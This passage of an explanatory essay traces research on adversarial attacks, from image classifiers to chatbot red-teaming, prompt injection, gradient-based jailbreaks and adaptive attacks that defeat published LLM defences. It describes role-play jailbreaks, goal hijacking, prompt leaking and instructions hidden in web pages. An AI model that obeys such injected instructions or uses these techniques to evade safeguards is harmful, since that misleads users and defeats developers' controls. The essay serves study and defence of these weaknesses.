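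An Lp bound is also a poor measure of what people can see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes most of the pixel values and so counts as a large perturbation. Two images can be the same L2 distance from an original even though one looks nearly identical to it and the other looks badly damaged.

The defence papers' own examples did not fit their rules either. Somebody who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over, which works from every angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs already go missing by accident, so a car has to cope with that anyway, and a classifier that resists subtle changes but misreads ordinary signs more often might make the car less safe. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can buy a spray that is meant to make a number plate unreadable in photographs. Forging a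 cheque to fool only the machine that reads the amount would work poorly, since a bank clerk who checked the transaction against the image would reverse the transaction.

Sceptics found some evidence of how ordinary people attack a classifier in the Not Hotdog app, which tells users whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Twitter users with no apparent expertise fooled it with everyday objects and with a dachshund in a hot dog costume. They did not try to be subtle and knew nothing about how the app worked.

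Gilmer and colleagues described the problem as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. A spam filter's score may separate spam from ordinary mail well until spammers rewrite their messages to lower it. Gilmer and colleagues did not think the problem was peculiar to neural networks. A filter with hand-written rules would fail in the same way, and camouflage can fool people too. Learned models deserve special attention because their failures can be hard to guess from how people or ordinary software fail.

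The law also fits what had happened to the research. Mądry's network for handwritten digits had withstood months of attacks within its Lp bound. Gilmer and colleagues left each digit legible and changed only the background, without limiting the size of the change, and accuracy fell to zero. When they drew random straight lines across the images, without using any information about the network, they typically needed six attempts to cause an error. The developers had optimised for the benchmark and gained little protection against attacks outside the Lp bound.

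Most of the five authors thought that a model which errs on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow, one of the five, replied in a separate passage that the share usually doesn't matter, and that security depends on whether an attacker can find the errors, repeat them and reuse them on other models. For example, the inputs that the fast gradient sign method produces have zero volume in the space of possible inputs, yet most undefended models fail on nearly all of them. In a footnote, he defended research on small changes as basic science that might later help with security.

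### In defence of the simple problem

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the Lp problem was intended as a toy problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose it because it was easy to evaluate, and they hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. If every allowed change is tiny, the correct label stays the same, so a program can score millions of attacks without a person labelling the images. But an attacker who may submit any picture of a cat can produce images that only a person can label.

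There is also a logical argument for starting with the toy. An attacker with more freedom can always do what a more limited attacker does. If S is the set of small changes and T is a larger set that includes them, then

the maximum over d in S of L(x + d, y) ≤ the maximum over d in T of L(x + d, y)

An attacker who may make large changes can also make small ones, so the model's loss under this stronger attack is at least as high. A model that fails against small changes therefore also fails against the stronger attacker.

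This holds only if the two attackers are otherwise alike, and they usually aren't. A spammer can write anything but, unlike many academic attackers, has no access to the weights and may get few attempts, so a model could fail the academic test and still hold up reasonably well against spammers. Passing the easier academic test also doesn't establish that a model can withstand a less restricted attacker, and Mądry's network is an example.

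The toy problem was also harder to measure than its inventors had hoped. Finding the worst change within an Lp bound is NP-hard, so no known method can do it exactly in reasonable time for large networks. Researchers had to rely on attacks that might miss it, and Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that had looked successful until somebody tried a better attack. They suggested testing models on kinds of change that the developers had not used in training, a test that is less demanding but more reliable.

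Carlini defended the simple problem on other grounds, with hindsight, in a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He showed a picture of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole and said that nobody is going to do this in practice, but in his view it still points to something fundamental about how easily all machine learning models can go wrong.

### Birds, bicycles and no confident mistakes

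Two months after the July 2018 critique, Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and three colleagues proposed a test without Lp bounds in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), a contest in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles. They chose the task because people find it trivial and because ordinary models could already get every normal test image right.

The model may answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It must be right on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so that it cannot win by always abstaining. Attackers get the program and its weights and may submit any image, as long as a panel of people agrees unanimously that it clearly shows a bird or clearly shows a bicycle. A single confident wrong answer on such an image breaks the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

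This changed the standard of success as well as the attacker's freedom. A network that misclassified a third of the attacked images could lead the field on robust accuracy, but here a single confident mistake was enough to lose. Brown and colleagues expected some people to call the goal hopeless after several years of slow progress, but they thought that using a very simple task and letting the network abstain made it approachable.

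Before opening the full contest, the organisers required defenders to beat three fixed attacks in a warm-up, one of which rotated and shifted the pictures. Some of the field's leading researchers thought a warm-up was necessary even though the task had only two answers and a small child could do it, so they probably didn't believe image models were very secure in 2018.

The rules depend on everyone agreeing about the right answer, so Brown and colleagues excluded ambiguous pictures. Abstaining is similar to a chat model refusing a request, but people disagree about which requests a chat model should refuse, and one that refused a fifth of ordinary requests would not be a good product.

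### A research problem or a threat?

Catherine Olsson, who had helped to design the contest, gave short talks on why anyone should care about adversarial examples. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, Olsson (2019) wrote that experts usually know the difference between an unsolved research problem and a real-world threat, but that journalists and people in policy often miss it. When a model labels an altered image of a cat as guacamole, it shows that researchers don't understand something important about their models, but not that such images put anyone in danger.

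She still thought the research problem deserved work, and she noted that the "adversary" need not be a person. A company that tests thousands of inputs and keeps the ones that earn the most clicks is also searching for a model's mistakes, whether or not it means to. This is close to the point about Goodhart's law and to the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016.

Carlini made a related complaint to his colleagues in a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*. He judged attacks by whether they contained new ideas, targeted a real system and assumed a realistic threat model. By these criteria, many offered little beyond new ideas. He argued that the field had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should now attack real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers.

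He wrote in his slides that "Lp perturbations don't matter", but only about malware, where an attacker cares whether the program runs, not how many bytes have changed. He also did not want researchers to give up on new ideas. He favoured attacking real systems because this would expose the limits of existing methods, since an attacker may not know the type of network, how the system preprocesses images, or even how to get an answer out of it. He thought too many papers solved known problems and too few identified new ones.

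### What companies worried about

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues asked people at 28 organisations which attack on their machine learning systems would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoned training data, six chose theft of the model, and only two chose adversarial examples. Nobody chose physical adversarial examples, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones. (The published counts add up to 29, so at least one is slightly off.) One security analyst was more concerned about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware, and said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

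These answers are good evidence of what the organisations prioritised, but they don't reliably show how much risk the attacks posed. Only five of the organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject, and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems. Many security analysts wrongly assumed that popular machine learning software was already secure against such attacks. The sample also left out start-ups and was weighted towards banks, hospitals, governments and security firms.

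One financial technology company, which used machine learning to give its customers tips, answered that it was worried about an "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay", the Microsoft chatbot that users had provoked into posting offensive messages in 2016. Siva Kumar and colleagues classified this worry as poisoning, because Tay had learned from what people wrote to it. The answer looks different today because the company feared that hostile users would make its system say something embarrassing, whatever method they used.

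Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had better evidence, because they had attacked deployed systems with millions of users and had full access to them. Ivan Evtimov, the lead author, had put stickers on stop signs three years earlier. The team agreed with Gilmer and colleagues that the most common kind of adversarial example in the literature is "not a significant concern for real-world deployments". Most attackers cannot adjust individual pixels inside a company's system, and those who can don't have to keep the changes small.

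The sceptics wrote that much cruder attacks were more likely and "just as hard to defend against", so they did not conclude that the systems were secure. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next would process an input it was not built to handle. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this.

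Evtimov and colleagues also recommended cutting off anyone who sends several suspicious inputs in a row, because in their experience attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of a system. They wanted to make attacks harder, since preventing them entirely was usually impossible. They did not name the company's products or weaknesses, so outsiders cannot check how typical these were.

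### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) gave the fullest statement of the view that attackers have simpler methods. They posted the paper on 29 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, but their case studies are older and deal with spam, phishing and malware.

The first case is Facebook's defence against spam. Academic researchers usually assume a single classifier that either blocks a post or lets it through. At Facebook a spammer has to get past four layers, which check whether a program is doing the posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether it behaves like a normal user's, and only then what the post contains. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible and may get different responses to the same post. The long series of queries that a black-box attack needs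 would probably trip the check for automation.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. The researchers went through about half of them until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion, then studied those closely. The phishers had blurred or cropped logos, changed the style of a company's name, or left the name out. These tricks take little effort, and phishers had used similar ones for decades.

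Apruzzese and colleagues admitted that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page whether its maker computed a gradient. They also searched only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A highly successful attack would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so their search would have excluded it. The study shows that simple tricks are common and partly effective, but it could easily have missed sophisticated ones.

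The third case was a 2021 contest to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but fooled seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. Research papers often use the number of queries to measure the effort of an attack, but in this contest it was probably a poor guide to human time. The winners used the fewest queries, but they were two professional researchers who finished on the last of 42 days, while one person working alone had finished by day 12 with 608 queries. Those dates exaggerate the difference in effort, because the winners were partly waiting to see what others did. Still, the team with the most queries had probably automated them and spent little human time.

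Research had focused on images more than on security threats such as malware. Apruzzese and colleagues found that among 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% experimented on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five tested a real system. They also quoted the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why anyone should prioritise adversarial examples when so many common attacks already got through. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) similarly cites 15 interviews with practitioners that found rudimentary attacks in actual use.

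The head of AI was arguing about what to fix first. The argument depends on a company having worse problems than its model, which is plausible for a spam filter behind three other layers. It also depends on simple attacks staying good enough for the attacker. If a company blocked those, attackers would have more reason to try sophisticated ones.

### The same taxonomy applied to a chat model

Gilmer and colleagues wrote more than four years before ChatGPT and did not consider chat models. Applying their taxonomy to chat models is an inference made with hindsight, and nothing below should count as a prediction by them or the other sceptics.

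Someone who wants a jailbreak starts with an empty text box. They have no original message to preserve and usually no bystander to deceive, so most defence papers had studied attacks unlike theirs. A spammer is a closer match, but spam has to carry an advertisement that people can read. A jailbreak prompt can be a story, text in a foreign language or gibberish, as long as the model's answer is useful, so the user has few or no constraints on what to write. Someone who plants instructions in a web page for a model to find may have less freedom if people will also read the page and might become suspicious.

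The case against Lp bounds therefore makes chat models look less secure, because it removes a limit on the attacker without replacing it. The full argument was that real attackers have more freedom than the academic ones, who were already succeeding. A reader in 2018 who remembered only that small-perturbation attacks were unrealistic could have felt wrongly reassured.

Knocking over a stop sign works because the attacker can get the desired result without fooling the model. Some users of a chat model can do the same by finding the forbidden information with a search engine. But an attacker who wants a company's assistant to insult a customer, or to write a thousand tailored scam messages, has to fool the model, and the easiest way to try is to type something and see what happens. The argument that real attackers use simple means therefore suggests that people will try rewording their requests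 long before they compute a gradient, but not that they will fail or give up.

Facebook's layers would also protect a chat model less well. They work partly by keeping spammers from knowing whether an attempt has succeeded, whereas a chat user sees within seconds whether the model has refused. A check for automated posting doesn't stop a person typing by hand, and a new prompt takes almost no effort to write. A developer can still screen the answers with a separate program, limit the number of attempts and close accounts, much as Evtimov and colleagues recommended. But a refused request is weaker evidence of an attack than a string of failed logins, because a cautious model also refuses many innocent questions.

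In 2019 few products gave the public a reason to search for a language model's mistakes, so Olsson could fairly class those mistakes as a research problem rather than a real-world threat. That would change once a company released a model that millions of people could question freely and that refused to give answers some of them wanted.

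## Did anyone foresee attacks on chat assistants in particular?

Some people foresaw attacks on chat assistants, but most of them worked on language rather than images. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at Facebook, DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that users would try to make chatbots misbehave, and measured how often such attempts succeeded. Software developers noticed a separate weakness, prompt injection, in September 2022. A few experienced image researchers joined the work on language models, which also drew on ordinary software security and one notorious public failure.

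### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it in less than a day, after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used his sentence as its epigraph.

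Tay differed from later chat models because it kept learning from its users, so hostile users could change how it treated everybody. They normally can't do that to a chat model with fixed weights. In their 2017 article "Why we should have seen that coming", Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argued that developers should expect and plan for attacks on public systems that learn from their users. Xu, Ju and colleagues wrote in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) that any model facing users has to be robust to attack, without limiting the claim to models that learn from them.

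Researchers also had evidence about how people treat chatbots. A 2015 study had found almost thirty times as much profanity when people talked to the chatbot Cleverbot as when they talked to another person. Older studies suggested that one in ten conversations with a bot might contain unprovoked abuse. By 2020 it was therefore easy to predict that some users would be hostile, but harder to predict how often their attacks would succeed against a system with safeguards.

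### From filters to chatbots

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, cited Tay as a reason to expect attacks, but they tested a classifier trained to recognise offensive messages, not a system that wrote messages. They asked paid online workers to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. After collecting 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier and asked the workers to try again. Workers could earn up to five points per session, with two attempts at each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

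The workers had to become subtler. When people wrote offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. Workers relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. A classifier trained on these adversarial messages scored 67.6 against the workers' attacks, while one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed offences and false alarms.

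But the improvement was limited. In a fourth round, workers continued an existing conversation, and their average score rose to 2.89. The classifier had trained only on single messages, and a message that is harmless by itself can be cruel as a reply. Even in the third round, 18.3% of the workers' messages got through. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, someone who made ten attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

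Dinan and colleagues suggested applying the same method to systems that write text, and Xu and colleagues, a Facebook team that included Dinan, did so the following year. Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with chatbots and tried to goad them into unsafe replies. The data set contains 5,784 conversations. About 40% of its messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. When new instructions advised the workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing, the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages and got more unsafe replies. The workers also succeeded more often later in a conversation. Xu and colleagues thought this was because the workers had learned that bot's weaknesses.

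Xu and colleagues used these conversations to train a classifier that checked both the user's messages and the chatbot's draft replies. When it detected a problem, the chatbot changed the subject, an early and rather crude form of refusal. On 180 test conversations, the unprotected chatbot replied safely 55% of the time and the protected one 94.4%, and people did not find the protected one significantly less engaging. However, workers had written the test conversations earlier, while attacking a range of chatbots. They could not adapt to the new classifier, so the 94.4% does not measure resistance to an adaptive attack.

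### Red teams at DeepMind and Anthropic

By 2020, researchers had also automated attacks on dialogue systems. Xu and colleagues cite work in which Liu and others used reinforcement learning to find inputs that led an unprotected model to give undesirable replies. In February 2022, Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, automated attacks on a much larger scale by using one language model to write questions for another. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. The developers had steered the chatbot's behaviour with a written introduction placed before each conversation, but had not trained it to refuse anything.

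Gopher gave offensive replies to 3.7% of half a million automatically written questions, or more than 18,000, according to a classifier trained on the data from Xu and colleagues. Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacking model for each offensive reply, which raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word. The attacking model kept exploiting one weakness, much as Goodfellow's repeated attack reuses a single misclassified picture. In a separate analysis of the original half-million questions, 1,709 replies repeated at least 13 consecutive words from Gopher's training data.

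Perez and colleagues also warned that outsiders could use language models to attack commercial ones automatically and on a large scale. They added that "adversaries only need one attack to succeed" and that the space of possible inputs is enormous. But they thought a company's own testers would have advantages too, because the company can limit how many queries outsiders send, has full access to the model and its training data, and can test before release. They expected that fixing failures in advance would make the released model "much harder to exploit".

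Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, went back to human attackers. At Anthropic they recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model
- a model whose prompt contained examples of helpful and harmless conversation
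- a model that drafted sixteen replies and showed only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to earn high ratings from that scoring model

Developers soon made chat models in broadly the last of these ways. The study's main finding was that larger models trained this way were harder to attack, as measured by the scoring model, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. This gave some reason to hope that larger chat models would be safer. But the training had optimised these models for the same score, and when the crowdworkers rated their own success, no version showed a clear trend with size. People also disagreed about what counted as success. Agreement among four raters was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The version with sixteen drafts was the hardest to attack,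 apparently because it tended to be evasive.

The discussion of limitations comes closest to describing what happened later. Anthropic's staff had attacked the models informally and found methods that did not appear in the crowdworkers' data. In one, they asked the version trained by reinforcement learning to play a malevolent character, and it produced offensive text. Ganguli and colleagues explained that this attack exploited the model's helpfulness. It would now be called a jailbreak, and they described it about three months before the release of ChatGPT. The crowdworkers' nearly 39,000 attempts had not included this fairly simple idea, which shows how little a large number of attempts can guarantee.

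### Minutes per failure

Success rates don't show how long a persistent attacker would need. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured that time in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a study at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their system continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. They chose this task because people could easily recognise failures, and used it as a stand-in for future systems whose mistakes might be catastrophic.

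Contractors tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. Some used a tool that highlighted the most influential words, using the gradient, and suggested replacements. After three rounds of adversarial training, the average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. At 26 minutes each, a contractor with the tool could still find about eighteen failures in an eight-hour day.

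After adversarial training, the failures that contractors found tended to be less blatant, such as an injury that the text only implied. However, the researchers found more blatant ones when they used the tool themselves, so the contractors' results understated what a skilled attacker could do. An ordinary test on randomly chosen stories would not have shown the improvement, because the classifier overlooked 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training.

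The classifier also blocked about a quarter of harmless text. This mattered little on this task, because the system could write another continuation.

### Instructions inside the data

Developers who built products on GPT-3 gave the model instructions in ordinary language, for example to translate a text into French, and then added the user's text. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that the user's text could contain an instruction, which GPT-3 would follow instead of translating it. He also tried versions in which the developer's instructions warned the model about such tricks.

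Simon Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) described these examples on 12 September and gave the problem its name. Willison, a software developer, took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a website's form and the site runs them as its own. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) explained that many attacks on software, including these two, depend on getting a program to treat a user's data as an instruction.

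Pranksters soon used the trick against a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3, as Willison noted on 16 September in *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022). In another post that day, *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to stop SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By contrast, Perez and colleagues hoped that testing before release would give defenders the advantage.

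Academic researchers were working on related questions at the same time. Branch and others wrote *Evaluating the susceptibility of pre-trained language models via handcrafted adversarial examples*, whose title uses the image field's term "adversarial examples". The reference list of *Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting (KROP)* (2024) dates the paper to 5 September, a week before Willison's post.

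In November, Fábio Perez (not the Perez of the DeepMind study) and Ian Ribeiro distinguished two forms of prompt injection. As *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes them, goal hijacking makes the model print a phrase the attacker chose instead of doing its task, and prompt leaking makes it reveal the developer's instructions. According to *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024), Perez and Ribeiro started from the observation that little research had dealt with malicious users.

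In Goodside's example, the user is also the attacker, and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) still lists this as a demonstrated threat to chatbots. But an attacker could also leave instructions in a web page or an email for somebody else's model to read. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) credits Greshake and others with introducing this threat, "indirect prompt injection", in 2023. The hijacked Twitter bot was an earlier, similar case, because strangers wrote the text it read.

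### The debt to image research

Dinan and colleagues took their method from a contest in secure programming and drew little on image research. They cited HotFlip and the reading-comprehension attacks of Jia and Liang, but none of the founding papers on adversarial examples. They thought image methods would be hard to apply to text, where small edits can change the meaning.

Xu and colleagues cited a 2018 survey by Henderson and others that listed adversarial examples among the ethical problems of dialogue systems. They also cited universal triggers and described them as "provocative statements", although the trigger that worked on GPT-2 was nonsense.

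Perez and colleagues drew more on adversarial-examples research. They cited Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transfer between models as a reason why keeping a model's details secret might give only limited protection. They also cited Goodfellow and colleagues on using gradients to find attacks, and regarded access to gradients as an advantage for a company's own testers. But they left out the nonsensical strings that a gradient search produces, because they wanted questions that real users might ask. Ganguli and colleagues also cited Szegedy and colleagues, but set such examples aside as "a different kind of attack" because people often cannot make sense of them. Neither study therefore tested whether nonsensical strings found by gradient search would work on a chatbot as they had on GPT-2.

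Ziegler and colleagues continued the image work most directly. They cited Goodfellow and Mądry on adversarial training, and replaced Lp bounds with the unrestricted inputs of the 2018 contest about birds and bicycles. Paul Christiano, one of that contest's six designers, had proposed their project. Two more of the six, Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson, helped write Anthropic's red-teaming study, as did Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. So the two fields shared some people, though the later papers often presented their attacks as new.

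### How specific were the warnings?

A useful prediction of jailbreaks and prompt injection would have included four points: users themselves would be the attackers, they would try to overcome a model's refusals, ordinary language would be enough, and instructions could be hidden in data. In the table, "explicit" means that a work stated the point or tested it directly, "implied" means that the point follows from the set-up or a nearby remark, and "absent" means that it was not part of the attack. The grades apply to the main attack or warning in each work.

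| Work | Written by | User as attacker | Refusal as target | Ordinary language | Instructions in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues, 2019 | Language researchers at Facebook | Explicit | Absent | Explicit | Absent |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | Language researchers at Facebook | Explicit | Implied | Explicit | Absent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Robustness and safety researchers | Implied | Absent | Explicit | Absent |
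| Perez and colleagues, February 2022 | Mostly DeepMind researchers | Explicit | Implied | Explicit | Absent |
| Ziegler and colleagues, May 2022 | Safety researchers at Redwood | Implied | Implied | Explicit | Absent |
| Ganguli and colleagues, August 2022 | Anthropic researchers | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Absent |
| Goodside and Willison, September 2022 | Users and developers of GPT-3 software | Explicit | Absent | Explicit | Explicit |
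| Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022 | Language-model researchers | Explicit | Absent | Explicit | Explicit |

Some of these grades are close calls. Xu and colleagues get "implied" for refusal because their chatbot changed the subject when its classifier detected a problem. Perez and colleagues get the same grade because they recommended training the chatbot on examples of people refusing to answer. The closest thing to a refusal in Ziegler and colleagues' work was a filter that withheld text. Ganguli and colleagues get "explicit" because their staff persuaded a model trained to be harmless to drop its restraint.

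Refusal probably came late because few earlier systems refused anything. Hidden instructions came later still, and the people who noticed them were combining their own instructions with strangers' text in real products. None of the eight entries in the table covers all four points, but the table leaves out what image researchers wrote or said elsewhere, so someone in that field may have recognized all four.

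General remarks about language models' weaknesses can be mistaken for predictions of attacks on chat assistants. *Pre-Trained Models* (2021), a survey of models such as BERT and GPT, called their lack of robustness "a serious security threat" once people deploy them. The survey defined the threat as small changes to an input, such as replacing words with synonyms, that cause a wrong classification. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (April 2022) raised the possibility that language models have hidden failures similar to those of vision models. The study compared models on pairs of sentences about which they disagreed, and it involved no user trying to make a model misbehave.

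## How well did the expectations hold once chat models were in use?

DeepMind's and Anthropic's red teams had not tried the gradient-guided searches that had broken image classifiers and made GPT-2 produce racist text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tried such searches on a chat model, and at first the model seemed to resist them well.

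Two published attacks were tested, each of which could add up to 30 word fragments to a conversation. An attack counted as successful when the reply contained a particular abusive word or phrase. The stronger attack succeeded 67% of the time in one setting and 84% in an easier one on GPT-2, which has no safety training. On Vicuna, an open chat model with safety training, it succeeded only 6% and 8% of the time, respectively. The weaker attack never succeeded more than 1% of the time on Vicuna.

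Safety training can't fully explain this. LLaMA, the model that was retrained to make Vicuna, had no safety training, yet the stronger attack succeeded on it only 2% of the time in the harder setting.

Carlini and colleagues built tests with known solutions to learn whether a failed attack meant that the model was robust or that the attack was weak. GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after the word "Barack", but a brute-force search finds rare openings after which it writes something else. They collected cases in which the unusual output had a probability of about one in a million, then tested whether the attacks could find any opening that produced it. The stronger attack passed 11.1% of the tests, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many word fragments as the known solution. They judged that the attacks were too weak to show that a chat model was robust, since they missed most of the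 solutions known to exist.

Carlini and colleagues' other evidence came from chat models that accept pictures as well as text. They altered pictures using projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, and made all four of the open models they tried produce the chosen abusive text every time. These models turn a picture into lists of numbers like the ones they use for words, so the result showed that some lists of numbers defeat the safety training. No one had yet proven that any actual text has the same effect, but Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed.

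A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) reported stronger automated attacks that worked on open chat models and often transferred to commercial ones.

### Text compared with pictures

Zou and colleagues thought that attacks on chat models were in one respect easier to judge than attacks on text classifiers. An attack on a classifier must not change the correct label, and critics had shown that synonym attacks often did. A chat model should not produce harmful content whatever the user writes, so nobody needs to check whether the altered text keeps its meaning. The concern about preserving meaning may also explain why attacks on chat models came so late. Fooling a film-review classifier with nonsense proves little, and Zou and colleagues suspected that researchers had applied the same reasoning to chat models, where it no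 longer held. Their own method was a modest improvement on a line of work that began with HotFlip in 2017.

Attacks also transferred between chat models, as they had between image models, but unevenly. "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" reported success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, counting a request as successful if any one of several attack texts worked. The paper noted that newer models seemed harder to attack, which counted somewhat against the view that attackers would always win. But the attacks were computed partly on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Image researchers already knew that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its imitator, so the comparison probably made GPT-3.5 look weaker relative to the others than it was.

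Researchers expected attack methods from images to carry over to language models. They were right about models that accept images and, after some delay, about text. The search for adversarial inputs transferred least well. Image attacks take little compute and work reliably, while comparable attacks on text remain slow and often fail, because following a gradient seldom leads to a real word.

### Do more capable systems escape?

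Papernot and Goodfellow claimed in 2016 that most machine learning algorithms fail against even a trivial adversary, which left room for hope that better systems would be different. Go programs were a good test because by 2022 the best of them played far better than any person. That year, Wang and colleagues attacked one of these, KataGo, which they expected to be unusually hard to exploit because a Go program's purpose is to beat an opponent.

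The attacking program used less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. The same strategy worked against two other strong Go programs. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move. More searching made it harder to exploit, but the attack still worked at search depths far beyond what KataGo needs to beat people.

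In March 2023, some of the same researchers argued that robustness would probably keep lagging behind capability. They knew of no learned system that performed a non-trivial task and had withstood a well-resourced attacker. Most attackers can no longer find serious flaws in major operating systems, but breaking a learned system was often alarmingly easy.

They also gave reasons to doubt their own view. Greater ability often improves robustness, and KataGo was known to misjudge positions that require careful counting, so its defeat may reflect a gap in its skill as much as a weakness in learned systems in general. They thought a general, highly capable system might be naturally robust, though they doubted this would happen soon.

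Chat models might even have an easier task than image classifiers. A classifier must label pictures of guacamole "guacamole" and never apply that label to a cat, while a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, considered this argument and were not persuaded, because the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, some of them harmless when read separately. (ML is machine learning, and an LLM is a large language model.)

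They also pointed out that an attack can "succeed" by doing very little. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence and it does, the output is harmful but nobody has learned anything about the model. The claim that every learned system can be attacked has held up so far, partly because it only requires that some attack exists, however much work it takes.

### Twelve published defences

By 2020, nearly every paper on image defences included an adaptive attack. Researchers who built defences for language models mostly dropped the practice. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* that these researchers usually tested a defence on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or with a general-purpose attack that took no account of how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues considered this testing worse than that done in image research a decade earlier.

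They attacked twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, using the method that seemed most likely to break each one. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
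| A separate filter | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A hidden check for tampering | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, 2% of a standard set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues connected this to a lesson from image research, that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. The kind of adversarial training that had worked for Mądry and colleagues generated new attacks throughout training, which is hard to do for text as long as good automated attacks are slow to run.

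Keeping a defence secret helped a little. Against one of the hidden checks, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how the check worked and 95% with full knowledge.

This is strong evidence that the twelve defences don't do what their inventors hoped. It is much weaker evidence about how much computing power an attack needs, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty and did not try to find the minimum. They picked the defences for variety, not at random. Carlini and Tramèr, who co-wrote the study, also led the 2020 study that broke thirteen image defences, so much of the evidence for this expectation comes from a small group of people. That matters less than it would for a survey or a forecast, because anyone can rerun a successful attack to check whether it works.

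### What layers add

Companies rarely rely on a single defence. OpenAI describes three layers: it trains the model to refuse, uses classifiers to check what passes through the system, and later searches for misuse so it can act against the people responsible. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and extended its coverage of universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more effort into the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that jailbreaks work much less well on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, even when they take many steps.

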